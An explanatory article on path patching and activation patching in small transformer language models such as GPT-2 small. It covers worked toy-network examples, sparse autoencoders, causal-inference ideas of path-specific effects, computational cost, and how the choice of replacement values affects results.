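# Path patching in small transformer language models: isolating the components responsible for a behaviour

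## What does it mean to find the part of a language model responsible for a behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Path patching is a technique for finding which connections inside such a network produce a given piece of its output. An experimenter changes the values that flow along chosen connections and measures how the predictions change. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations behind a network's outputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching in a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

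The standard example is the incomplete sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word. Before asking which part of the model is responsible for this behaviour, researchers have to define what counts as a part and exactly what the behaviour is.

### How a small transformer predicts the next token

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words (each name in the example is one token). The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is called an embedding, and in GPT-2 small it is a list of 768 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds its output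 to. No part overwrites the stream, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block comes first, and it moves information between token positions. It consists of 12 attention heads that work in parallel. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, and turns these scores into weights that add up to one. It then averages the value vectors using those weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at the current position. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

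$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

If a head's attention weight at the final "to" falls almost entirely on "Mary", the vector it adds there is computed almost entirely from the residual stream at "Mary". The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the values determine what information the head moves.

The second block is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It processes each position separately, multiplying the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applying a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplying by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) converts the logits into probabilities.

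### From a running sum to a graph

Write $a_k$ for the output of the attention block in layer $k$ and $m_k$ for that of the MLP. The stream after the last layer is then just

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + \dots + a_{12} + m_{12},$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew out what follows from this. The unembedding is a matrix, and a matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of its effects on each term, so every block makes its own separate contribution to the logits. The same holds in the middle of the network. A head in layer 9 computes its query by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and the result contains one term from the embedding, one from layer 1, one from layer 2 and so on. Layer 2 can therefore influence layer 9 directly, with nothing in layers 3 to 8 involved. Elhage and colleagues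 called the product of the two matrices concerned (the one through which layer 2 adds its output, and the one through which layer 9 reads the stream) a "virtual weight" between the two layers.

The additivity holds for a block's input, but the attention weights and the MLP's nonlinear function then combine the terms in ways that cannot be separated again. Layer normalisation, which re-centres and rescales the stream before each block, is another limit. Most of it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but the scale factor depends on the whole stream, so a large change in one part's output slightly alters how strongly every other part's output counts.

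All this makes it natural to draw the model as a *computational graph*. The nodes are the parts, and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one is a direct input to the other. Because of the residual stream, each node has an edge to every node in the layers after it. A *path* is a chain of edges. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, used a toy network with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose output is

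$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

There are four paths here from input to output: straight through, via $f_0$ only, via $f_1$ only, and via $f_0$ and then $f_1$. Each further block doubles the count, so GPT-2 small, with 24 blocks, has about 17 million paths. Counting the heads separately gives about $10^{17}$, too many to test one at a time, even before distinguishing token positions or the three inputs of each head.

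The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the graph. A node can be a whole layer, a head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron. A *circuit* is a subset of nodes and edges claimed to produce a behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the sentence about Mary and John contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

### What fixes a behaviour

An experiment needs a more precise definition of a behaviour than "the model works out who receives the drink". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset, which makes the dataset part of the definition. A head that moves names in one kind of sentence may do something unrelated in computer code, so a result about its role in those sentences is not evidence of what it does in code. Wang and colleagues built their dataset from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places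 and objects.

The second ingredient is a comparison. The *reference input* is the one whose behaviour the experimenter wants to explain, and the *counterfactual input* is a second one that supplies replacement values. Take this pair, in which a single name differs:

- Reference: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- Counterfactual: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

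Both sentences are English, both mention a store, and both call for a name next. A part of the model that detects any of those things produces much the same output on both, so swapping its output between the two runs changes little, and the experiment will miss it even if the model could not do the task without it. The pair can reveal the parts that track *which* name is right. Changing the counterfactual sentence changes which parts the experiment can find, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, worked through several variants for this kind of sentence. If the giver in the second clause becomes Alice, no name occurs twice, and the comparison finds parts that depend on the repetition. If Mary and John trade places throughout, the right answer is still the first name in the sentence, so parts that track only its position do not show up in the results.

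Finally, the behaviour has to be measured with a number. The usual measure for this task is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 5 and "John" a logit of 2, the difference is 3, which makes Mary $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as John. Anything that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change the difference. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small (odds of roughly 35 to 1), and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

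*KL divergence* compares whole distributions instead. For a reference distribution $P$ and an altered one $Q$ over next tokens $t$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they part. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the model gives Mary 0.8, John 0.1 and "the" 0.1. An intervention changes these to 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55. Mary is still eight times as probable as John, so the logit difference has not moved from $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The KL divergence is 0.45, because the model now mostly expects "the". Whether the intervention damaged the behaviour depends on which of these numbers defines it.

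### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment is *activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual input and stores the output of one node, such as an attention head. The experimenter then runs the model on the reference input, replaces that head's output with the stored value, lets everything after the head recompute as usual, and records the metric. Repeating this for each of the 144 heads shows which ones matter for the difference between the two sentences.

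Putting counterfactual values into the reference run is called *noising*, and it tests whether the behaviour needs the original value. *Denoising* puts reference values into the counterfactual run and tests whether restoring one value is enough to bring the behaviour back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes denoising as three runs (reference, counterfactual and patched) and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. If the Mary-minus-John difference is 3 on the reference sentence and −3 on the counterfactual, and restoring one head raises the counterfactual difference to −1, that head has recovered 2 of the 6 units, or a third.

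*Ablation* removes a part's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. But zero is arbitrary, and later parts may depend on the output having its usual size, so researchers often use the part's average output or its output on another input instead. The second option is called resampling and is the same as noising.

With all these interventions, patching a head changes the input of every later node that reads from it. If the logit difference collapses, we can't tell from the measurement whether the head acted on the logits directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues addressed this with path patching, which replaces a node's value along some of the routes out of it and leaves the others unchanged.

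### Locating a part and explaining it

Neither kind of patching shows what a part computes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the word *localisation* only for finding which parts matter, and set aside the question of what those parts do. Suppose that patching one head cuts the logit difference from 3 to 1. From this result alone, we can't tell whether the head could have been raising Mary's logit or lowering John's. We also can't tell whether it might copy any name it attends to or respond only to a few common names.

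Choosing between them requires other evidence. Wang and colleagues located three heads with a strong positive effect on the logits and guessed that these heads copy names. They first checked the attention weights and found that, at the final position, the heads placed an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They then tested for copying without using the sentence's own attention pattern. They took the residual stream at each name token after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head were attending to that token alone. The name was among the five tokens the result favoured most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching alone would not have supplied this evidence for an *explanation*, a claim about what the heads compute.

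### Units smaller than a head

Even a well-understood head is a coarse unit. Its output vector may carry a name, the name's position and the fact that the name occurred twice, and patching the head replaces all of this at once. Single neurons are finer units, but researchers found early on that many are *polysemantic*, meaning they activate in several unrelated contexts. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving features overlapping directions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

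If features are directions, one can try to learn the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that does this for the activation vectors at one place in the model. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $f(x)$, the code, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a *latent*. The decoder has one direction per latent and computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by multiplying each active latent's direction by its value and adding the results. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the *reconstruction error*. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4.2), three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and there are no bias terms. If only the third latent is active, with a value of 5,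 the reconstruction is (3, 4) and the error is (0, 0.2). The number of active latents, here one, is the code's *L0*.

Training pulls two ways, since the loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the code for having many active latents. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values, which had the side effect of shrinking those values. Two designs from 2024 avoid this:

- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and penalises L0 itself.
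- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, so the experimenter sets L0 by hand.

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can make a model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation vector inside GPT-4 with its reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its compute.

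Patching works on latents with little change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran a 410-million-parameter model on a sentence of the Mary-and-John type and on a variant with one name replaced. For each chosen latent, they took the difference between its values on the two sentences, multiplied it by the latent's direction, and added the result to the residual stream. They then measured the KL divergence between the patched output and the model's output on the variant. Approximating the variant's output took fewer patches with latents than with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, so the latents isolated the behaviour more precisely than that baseline did.

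Researchers now dispute whether SAE latents are the right fine-grained unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Neurons are also parts of the model itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are also predictable and can be described briefly. The same month, Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, so it seems that a neuron can be polysemantic across a whole corpus and still usually contribute only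 one concept at a time.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published within weeks, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the absolute number rose about twentyfold. That increase makes it harder to read a circuit neuron by neuron in a large model, but it matters less in a tiny one.

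The neuron results also concern only the MLP blocks. The residual stream has no natural axes comparable to neurons. Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An experimenter who wants fine-grained units there still has to learn a set of directions from the activations and accept whatever reconstruction error remains.

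## How does path patching separate one route through the network from another?

In this example, the first block of the two-block toy network doubles its input, so $f_0(x) = 2x$. The second outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't, so $f_1(u) = \max(0, u - 4)$. On a reference input of 2, $f_0$ outputs 4, $f_1$ receives 2 + 4 = 6 and outputs 2, and the network outputs 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. On a counterfactual input of 0, both blocks and the network output 0.

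If activation patching sets the output of $f_0$ to 0, $f_1$ receives only 2, which is below its threshold, and the network's output falls from 8 to 2. But $f_0$ feeds both the final sum and $f_1$, and the patch removes its value from both at once, so the total drop of 6 doesn't show how much of the loss came through each route.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two mechanisms by which a part A of a transformer can affect the output C. In mediation, A affects C only through a third part, B. In amplification, A acts on C directly, while B takes input from A and boosts or partly cancels its signal. Patching either A or B changes the output in both cases. In a large network, the sizes of the effects don't show which mechanism is at work. If patching A lowers the output by 3 units and patching B lowers it by 2, the remaining unit may have travelled directly from A to C or through some part that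 nobody has patched. To tell the two mechanisms apart, the experimenter has to change what C receives directly from A without changing what B receives from A.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, describes this in terms from causal inference. Replacing a node's value everywhere it is used measures its *total effect* on a later node, while replacing it only in that later node's input measures its *direct effect*.

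### One sender, one receiver, four runs

Wang and colleagues designed path patching to measure direct effects between attention heads. The experimenter picks a *sender*, which is one head, and one or more *receivers*. A receiver is either the query, key or value of a later head, or the residual stream after the last layer. To find out whether an early head influences where a later head attends, for instance, the experimenter would make the early head the sender and the later head's query the receiver. The procedure then takes four runs of the model:

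1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the reference input and store the output of every head.
3. Run it on the reference input again, with the sender's output set to its counterfactual value and every other head frozen, meaning that its output stays at the value stored in run 2. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. Record the value that the receiver would take under these conditions.
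4. Run it on the reference input once more, changing only the receiver, which takes the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver recompute as usual, and measure the metric.

Run 3 separates the routes by holding the frozen heads' outputs at their values from the reference input, so the change in the sender's output cannot reach the receiver through any head between them. Run 4 keeps only the recorded value from run 3. The sender's output is restored to its original value, and the other components that read from the sender receive that original output instead of the counterfactual one.

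In the toy network, path patching divides the 6 units between two routes. Let $f_0$ be the sender and $f_1$ the receiver. In run 3, $f_0$ outputs 0, so $f_1$ receives 0 + 2 = 2. In run 4, $f_0$ outputs 4 again, but $f_1$ still takes 2 as its input and outputs 0. The network therefore outputs 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 instead of the original 8, so the route through $f_1$ contributes 2 units. If the receiver is the final sum instead, run 3 freezes $f_1$ at 2 and the sum becomes 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, so the direct route contributes 4 units.

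Wang and colleagues compared the logit difference in run 4 with the untouched model's, averaging over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Their counterfactual sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no correct answer. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver to find the heads that act directly on the logits. They then made those heads the receivers and looked for the heads that fed them, working backwards through the model.

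The result from run 4 reflects more than the step from sender to receiver. The model recomputes everything after the receiver, so the changed value can reach the logits by any route out of the receiver. When an experiment has several receivers, each takes the value recorded for it in run 3, so a later receiver doesn't respond to the change in an earlier one.

### What "direct" still includes

Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" effect in their procedure is one that doesn't pass through another attention head, though it may pass through MLPs. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, a head in the tenth layer has three MLPs between its output and the logits: the one in its own layer and those in the two layers above. A route can pass through or around each MLP, which makes eight routes, and the procedure patches all eight together. For a head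 in the first layer, there are $2^{12}$, or 4,096, routes.

All these routes stay at one token position, because only attention heads move information between positions and the other heads are frozen. A sender can therefore change a receiver's query only by writing at the position where the receiver computes that query. To change the receiver's keys or values, the sender must write at the positions the receiver reads from.

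The toy network shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose $f_0$ is a head, $f_1$ is an MLP and the receiver is the final sum. In run 3, $f_1$ now recomputes its output instead of staying at 2. It receives 2 and outputs 0, so the sum is 2. The "direct" effect of $f_0$ is then 6 units, the same as under activation patching, so the procedure has not separated the direct route from the one through $f_1$.

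For the sentences about Mary and John, treating the MLPs as part of the direct path was reasonable but not harmless. Wang and colleagues were studying attention heads, and in early tests the model still performed well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first. The later MLPs therefore together contribute to the task, and a head's measured direct effect may include some of what they do with its output. To exclude this, an experimenter can freeze the MLPs too, leaving the residual connection as the only open route between sender and receiver.

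### A separate copy of the input for every path

The sender-receiver procedure handles one connection at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood Research, generalised it to any set of complete paths from input to output by rewriting the computational graph so that no two paths share anything.

The rewriting is mechanical. Find a node whose output has more than one reader, and copy that node, together with everything it depends on, until each reader has its own copy. Repeat until every node has a single reader. The operation's name is *Treeify*, because the result is a tree with the output at the root and copies of the input at the leaves. For the toy network it gives

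$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Each leaf now belongs to exactly one path. The value $x_0$ goes straight to the output, $x_1$ goes through $f_0$ only, $x_2$ through $f_1$ only, and $x_3$ through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. If all four leaves hold the same value, the tree computes what the original network computed. The experimenter has simply gained more places to intervene, and can feed the reference input to some leaves and the counterfactual to others:

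| Leaves that receive the counterfactual 0 | Calculation | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $f_1(4+2) + 4 + 2$ | 8 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ (the node $f_0$, for all its readers) | $f_1(0+2) + 0 + 2$ | 2 | 6 |
| $x_3$ only (the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$) | $f_1(0+2) + 4 + 2$ | 6 | 2 |
| $x_1$ only (the path from $f_0$ straight to the output) | $f_1(4+2) + 0 + 2$ | 4 | 4 |
| All four | $f_1(0+0) + 0 + 0$ | 0 | 8 |

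Patching a node is the special case of path patching in which every path through that node carries the counterfactual. Patching whole nodes can't reproduce every path patch, because it can't change $x_3$ while leaving both $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call paths strictly more expressive than nodes. In this scheme, the sender-receiver procedure gives the counterfactual to every leaf whose path enters the sender, continues to the receiver without passing through another head, and leaves the receiver by any route.

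The effects of patching the two paths through $f_0$ add up to the effect of patching the node, 2 + 4 = 6, because the paths split at $f_0$ and meet again only in a sum. When paths meet inside a nonlinear function, their effects may not add up. For example, patching either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone has an effect of 2, and patching both together also has an effect of 2.

When several paths carry counterfactual values, the experimenter has to decide whether those values should all come from the same input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a single counterfactual input, partly to handle networks that compute the same thing several times. Suppose three blocks compute the same function $f$ and a later node averages their outputs. If the blocks share a counterfactual input $x_c$, the average is $f(x_c)$, which the later node could well receive on a real input. If each block has a different counterfactual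 input, the node receives the average of three unrelated values, which may be unlike anything it has received before.

Another reason to patch paths with the same counterfactual is that they can cancel. If $f_0(x) = -x$, the sum $x + f_0(x)$ is always zero. With a reference input of 5 and a counterfactual of 3, patching the skip path alone gives 3 − 5 = −2, and patching the path through $f_0$ alone gives 5 − 3 = 2, so each path looks important. Patching both with 3 gives 3 − 3 = 0, which correctly shows that the pair contributes nothing. Patching the skip path with 3 and the path through $f_0$ with 1 would give 2, and the pair would seem to matter.

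### Patching one path, or patching all the others

An experimenter can use the tree to patch a single path and look for a change in the output, or to propose that a certain set of paths accounts for the behaviour, patch every other path, and expect no change. Much of the earlier work on language models took the first, more direct approach. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who replaced "nurse" with "man" in the prompt "The nurse said that", patched individual neurons and heads, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "she" to "he". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead patch the paths they hypothesise to be unimportant.

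Write $G(x_r)$ for the network's output on a reference input $x_r$. Let $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ be the tree's output when the paths that hypothesis $H$ calls important receive $x_r$ and all other paths receive the counterfactual $x_c$. The *average unexplained effect* is the expected distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

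Here $D$ is a distribution over pairs of inputs, and $\delta$ measures dissimilarity, such as the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two distributions. Because $\delta$ is applied to each pair before averaging, an increase on one pair can't cancel a decrease on another. A perfect hypothesis has an AUE of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that requiring exactly zero was too strict for modern networks, because it forced them to narrow the dataset severely or include nearly every node.

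An AUE of 2 is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. The *average total effect* (ATE) supplies the scale. It is the same quantity for the hypothesis that no path matters, so that every path receives the counterfactual:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big], \qquad \text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}} .$$

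Suppose we hypothesize that the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ is unimportant and the other three paths are important. With a reference input of 2 and a counterfactual input of 0, the unexplained effect is 2 and the total effect is 8, so the hypothesis explains 75% of the total effect. A second pair has the same reference input but a counterfactual input of 1. Its unexplained effect is also 2, but its total effect is only 5, because the network outputs 3 on an input of 1. Over both pairs, the average unexplained effect (AUE) is 2 and the average total effect (ATE) is 6.5, so the proportion explained drops to 69%.

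The percentage can be negative, since patching the supposedly unimportant paths may disturb the output more than replacing the whole input would. It can also make a bad hypothesis look good when the denominator is very large. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that is usually right with high confidence and is scored by its loss on the correct answer. Swapping in an unrelated input makes that loss enormous, so even a poor hypothesis scores near 100%. An average can also hide a few inputs on which the hypothesis fails completely. For applications where rare failures matter, they suggest looking at the maximum instead.

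The two uses of the tree can give opposite impressions of the same path. Patching $x_3$ alone lowers the output by 2 units, so the path through both blocks matters. But the hypothesis that *only* this path matters explains 0% on the pair (2, 0), because with the other three leaves at zero, $f_1$ receives exactly 4, which doesn't exceed its threshold, and the network outputs zero. The hypothesis that only $x_0$ and $x_1$ matter leaves out $f_1$ and still explains 75%. A change after patching one path is evidence that the network used the path in that setting, but it is little evidence of what the path could do alone. If the output doesn't change after patching all the other paths, that is evidence that the chosen paths are enough on the tested inputs. It doesn't prove that the network wasn't using the other paths, since they may have been computing the same thing in parallel.

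Heimersheim and Nanda compare denoising with noising using an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words there and raises the logit of "Prize". In denoising, the experimenter starts from a run on random words and can bring "Prize" back by restoring two connections, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then recomputes and its output reaches the neuron. In noising, the experimenter starts from the reference run and replaces everything outside the circuit, so three connections have to stay intact, those two and the one from the head to the neuron. Denoising therefore requires only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising requires all of it. In both cases, path patching can show whether the head, the neuron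 or both depend on the word "Peace", which patching its embedding could not.

### Path-specific effects

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences faced the same problem long before path patching existed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. Pearl defines the drug's *natural direct effect* as the change in the disease when a patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The *natural indirect effect* is the change when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

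Both definitions are difficult to apply because they combine facts about one patient under two incompatible conditions. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a doctor has to treat the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Randomly assigning patients to two large groups doesn't solve this, because it shows how the groups differ on average, not what each person would have done in the other group.

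Pearl then extended the idea to the *path-specific effect*, which is the effect along any chosen set of routes. In Pearl's example, X affects Z, X and Z both affect W, and Z and W both affect the outcome Y. The aim is to measure the effect along X → Z → W → Y. Holding Z or W constant would block that route, so Pearl leaves the variables free and changes what each equation receives, which he calls "path switching, instead of variable fixing". The equation for W takes the new value of Z and the old value of X, and the equation for Y takes the new W and the old Z.

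The toy network has almost the same graph, with $f_0$ as Z and $f_1$ as W. In Pearl's recipe, $f_1$ receives the counterfactual value of $f_0$ and the reference value of $x$, and the final sum receives the new $f_1$ and the reference $f_0$. The output changes from 8 to 6, as in the table. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe $G_H$ as a deterministic version of the path-specific effect. However, the paths that Pearl selects for study are the ones that are unimportant under their hypothesis.

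Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments on a population can determine such an effect. Their example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia then needs two values at once, the value it has with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value it has without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. They proved that whenever a recanting witness is present, no amount of experimental data determines the path-specific effect.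 Experiments can determine the corresponding effect with painkiller use held fixed, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so never need two values.

Their proof uses two models that agree on every possible experiment but differ in what happens to individuals. Translated into the language of the example, a trial might find pneumonia in a third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated ones. Imagine three equally common kinds of patient:

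- In one model, the drug prevents pneumonia in the first kind of patient and causes it in the other two, so it changes everyone's condition.
- In the other model, one kind has pneumonia regardless, another never has it, and the drug causes it only in the third.

Both models predict one third and two thirds. A path-specific effect can depend on which model is right, because calculating it requires knowing what happens to the *same* patient with and without the drug.

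In the toy network, $f_0$ is a recanting witness for the path through $f_1$ because it passes its counterfactual value to $f_1$ but its reference value to the final sum. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) observes that this structure, which Avin and colleagues identified, is unavoidable in transformers because the residual stream carries information around every part that an experimenter might patch.

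An experimenter can get past this obstacle by running the network twice, once on the original input and once on the counterfactual input. The weights stay fixed and the same input produces the same activations each time, so the experimenter can observe both responses directly instead of inferring one from a similar network. The experimenter records both values of $f_0$, 4 and 0, and gives one to each reader. This can't be done with patients. In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) note that assumptions about how one unit would respond to two conflicting treatments are generally impossible to test by experiment. They mention logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception, and a transformer running on a computer belongs in the same category.

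Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also arranged interventions in a hierarchy that fits the methods for networks well. A node intervention sets a variable for all the variables that depend on it directly, as activation patching does. An edge intervention sets it for only one of them. In their example, if smoking harmed the heart only through nicotine, giving smokers nicotine-free cigarettes would simulate not smoking for the heart alone. A path intervention sets the variable for one complete chain of later variables. Each type includes the previous one as a special case. With the MLPs frozen, the sender-receiver procedure is an edge intervention that starts from a head, while the treeified graph allows path interventions.

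A path-specific effect can be hard to interpret even when it is computed exactly. The patched network combines activations from the reference and counterfactual inputs, and perhaps no real sentence would produce that combination.

### How the cost grows

Measuring one connection takes four runs of the model, but two of them store activations that can be reused for every connection tested on the same pair of inputs. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against a single receiver therefore takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs per pair of sentences, or 58,000 runs for 200 pairs. Testing every head against the query, key and value of every head in a later layer involves 28,512 connections (66 pairs of layers, 144 pairs of heads in each, three inputs). This is a lot of computation but manageable for a small model. Larger models require much more, because the number of connections grows roughly with the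 square of the number of heads.

The number of complete paths doubles with every block, and many paths share each edge. In a network of 24 blocks, a path that uses the edge from block 10 to block 15 can include or skip each of the nine blocks before it and each of the nine after it, so $2^{18}$, or 262,144, paths share that edge. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) object to edge patching because it mixes in the effects of all the other paths that share the edge.

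Their alternative follows one path from the input to the logits and keeps track only of the *change* at each step. If a node $b$ normally receives $x_b$, and the previous node on the path has changed its output by $\Delta_a$, then $b$ passes on

$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b),$$

and only the next node on the path receives it. For the path through both blocks of the toy network, the input changes by −2. The change at $f_0$ is $f_0(0) - f_0(2) = -4$, and the change at $f_1$ is $f_1(6 - 4) - f_1(6) = -2$. The output drops from 8 to 6, as it did in the tree. Testing one path in this way is cheap, since only the nodes on the path need recomputing.

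Testing a hypothesis about millions of paths can be cheap too. Nobody has to build the whole tree, because most of its branches are identical copies. If the hypothesis is that only the path through $f_1$ alone matters, the tree computes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_c) + x_c ,$$

and $f_0(x_c)$ appears twice. The software of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calculates it once and stores it. This works only because every unimportant path carries the same counterfactual, which is a practical argument for that choice on top of the conceptual ones. The cost of a test then depends on how many different mixtures of reference and counterfactual the hypothesis creates at each node. A claim that nothing passing through a certain head matters creates few of them, however many paths run through the head.

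Finding a hypothesis worth testing takes the most work. Any set of paths could be the important one, so the toy network's four paths allow $2^4 = 16$ hypotheses. A third block raises this to 256 and a fourth to 65,536. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, then moving to finer ones, and using path patching last, when there are only a few parts whose connections are in doubt. Brunello and colleagues automate a similar search, working backwards from the logits and extending a partial path only while its measured effect stays above a threshold.

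## How do the replacement values and the metric change the answer?

After choosing which paths to patch, an experimenter has to decide what values to put into them and what to measure at the output. Either decision can change which parts of the model seem to matter.

Suppose an attention head reads the token before a hyphen and adds two values to the residual stream. The first is 10 if that token is a number and −10 if it isn't. The second is the number itself. On the text "40-", the head outputs (10, 40). Here is what later layers would receive under four common replacements:

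| Replacement | Value received | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | Everything, including the fact that there is a number |
| Mean over prompts with the numbers 0 to 100 | (10, 50) | Which number it is |
| Resampled from "73-" | (10, 73) | Which number it is, with a specific wrong one in its place |
| Gaussian noise added to the number's embedding | Unpredictable, perhaps (−2, 15) | Usually both |

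Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on any part of the head's output. Mean ablation and resampling test whether it depends on the part of the output that varies between inputs, because both leave the constant part in place. Gaussian noise tests whether the model depends on the noised token being recognisable.

The mean also depends on the dataset. If the experimenter averaged over ordinary text in which one token in fifty is a number, the first value would be −9.6, and mean ablation would remove the evidence that a number is present.

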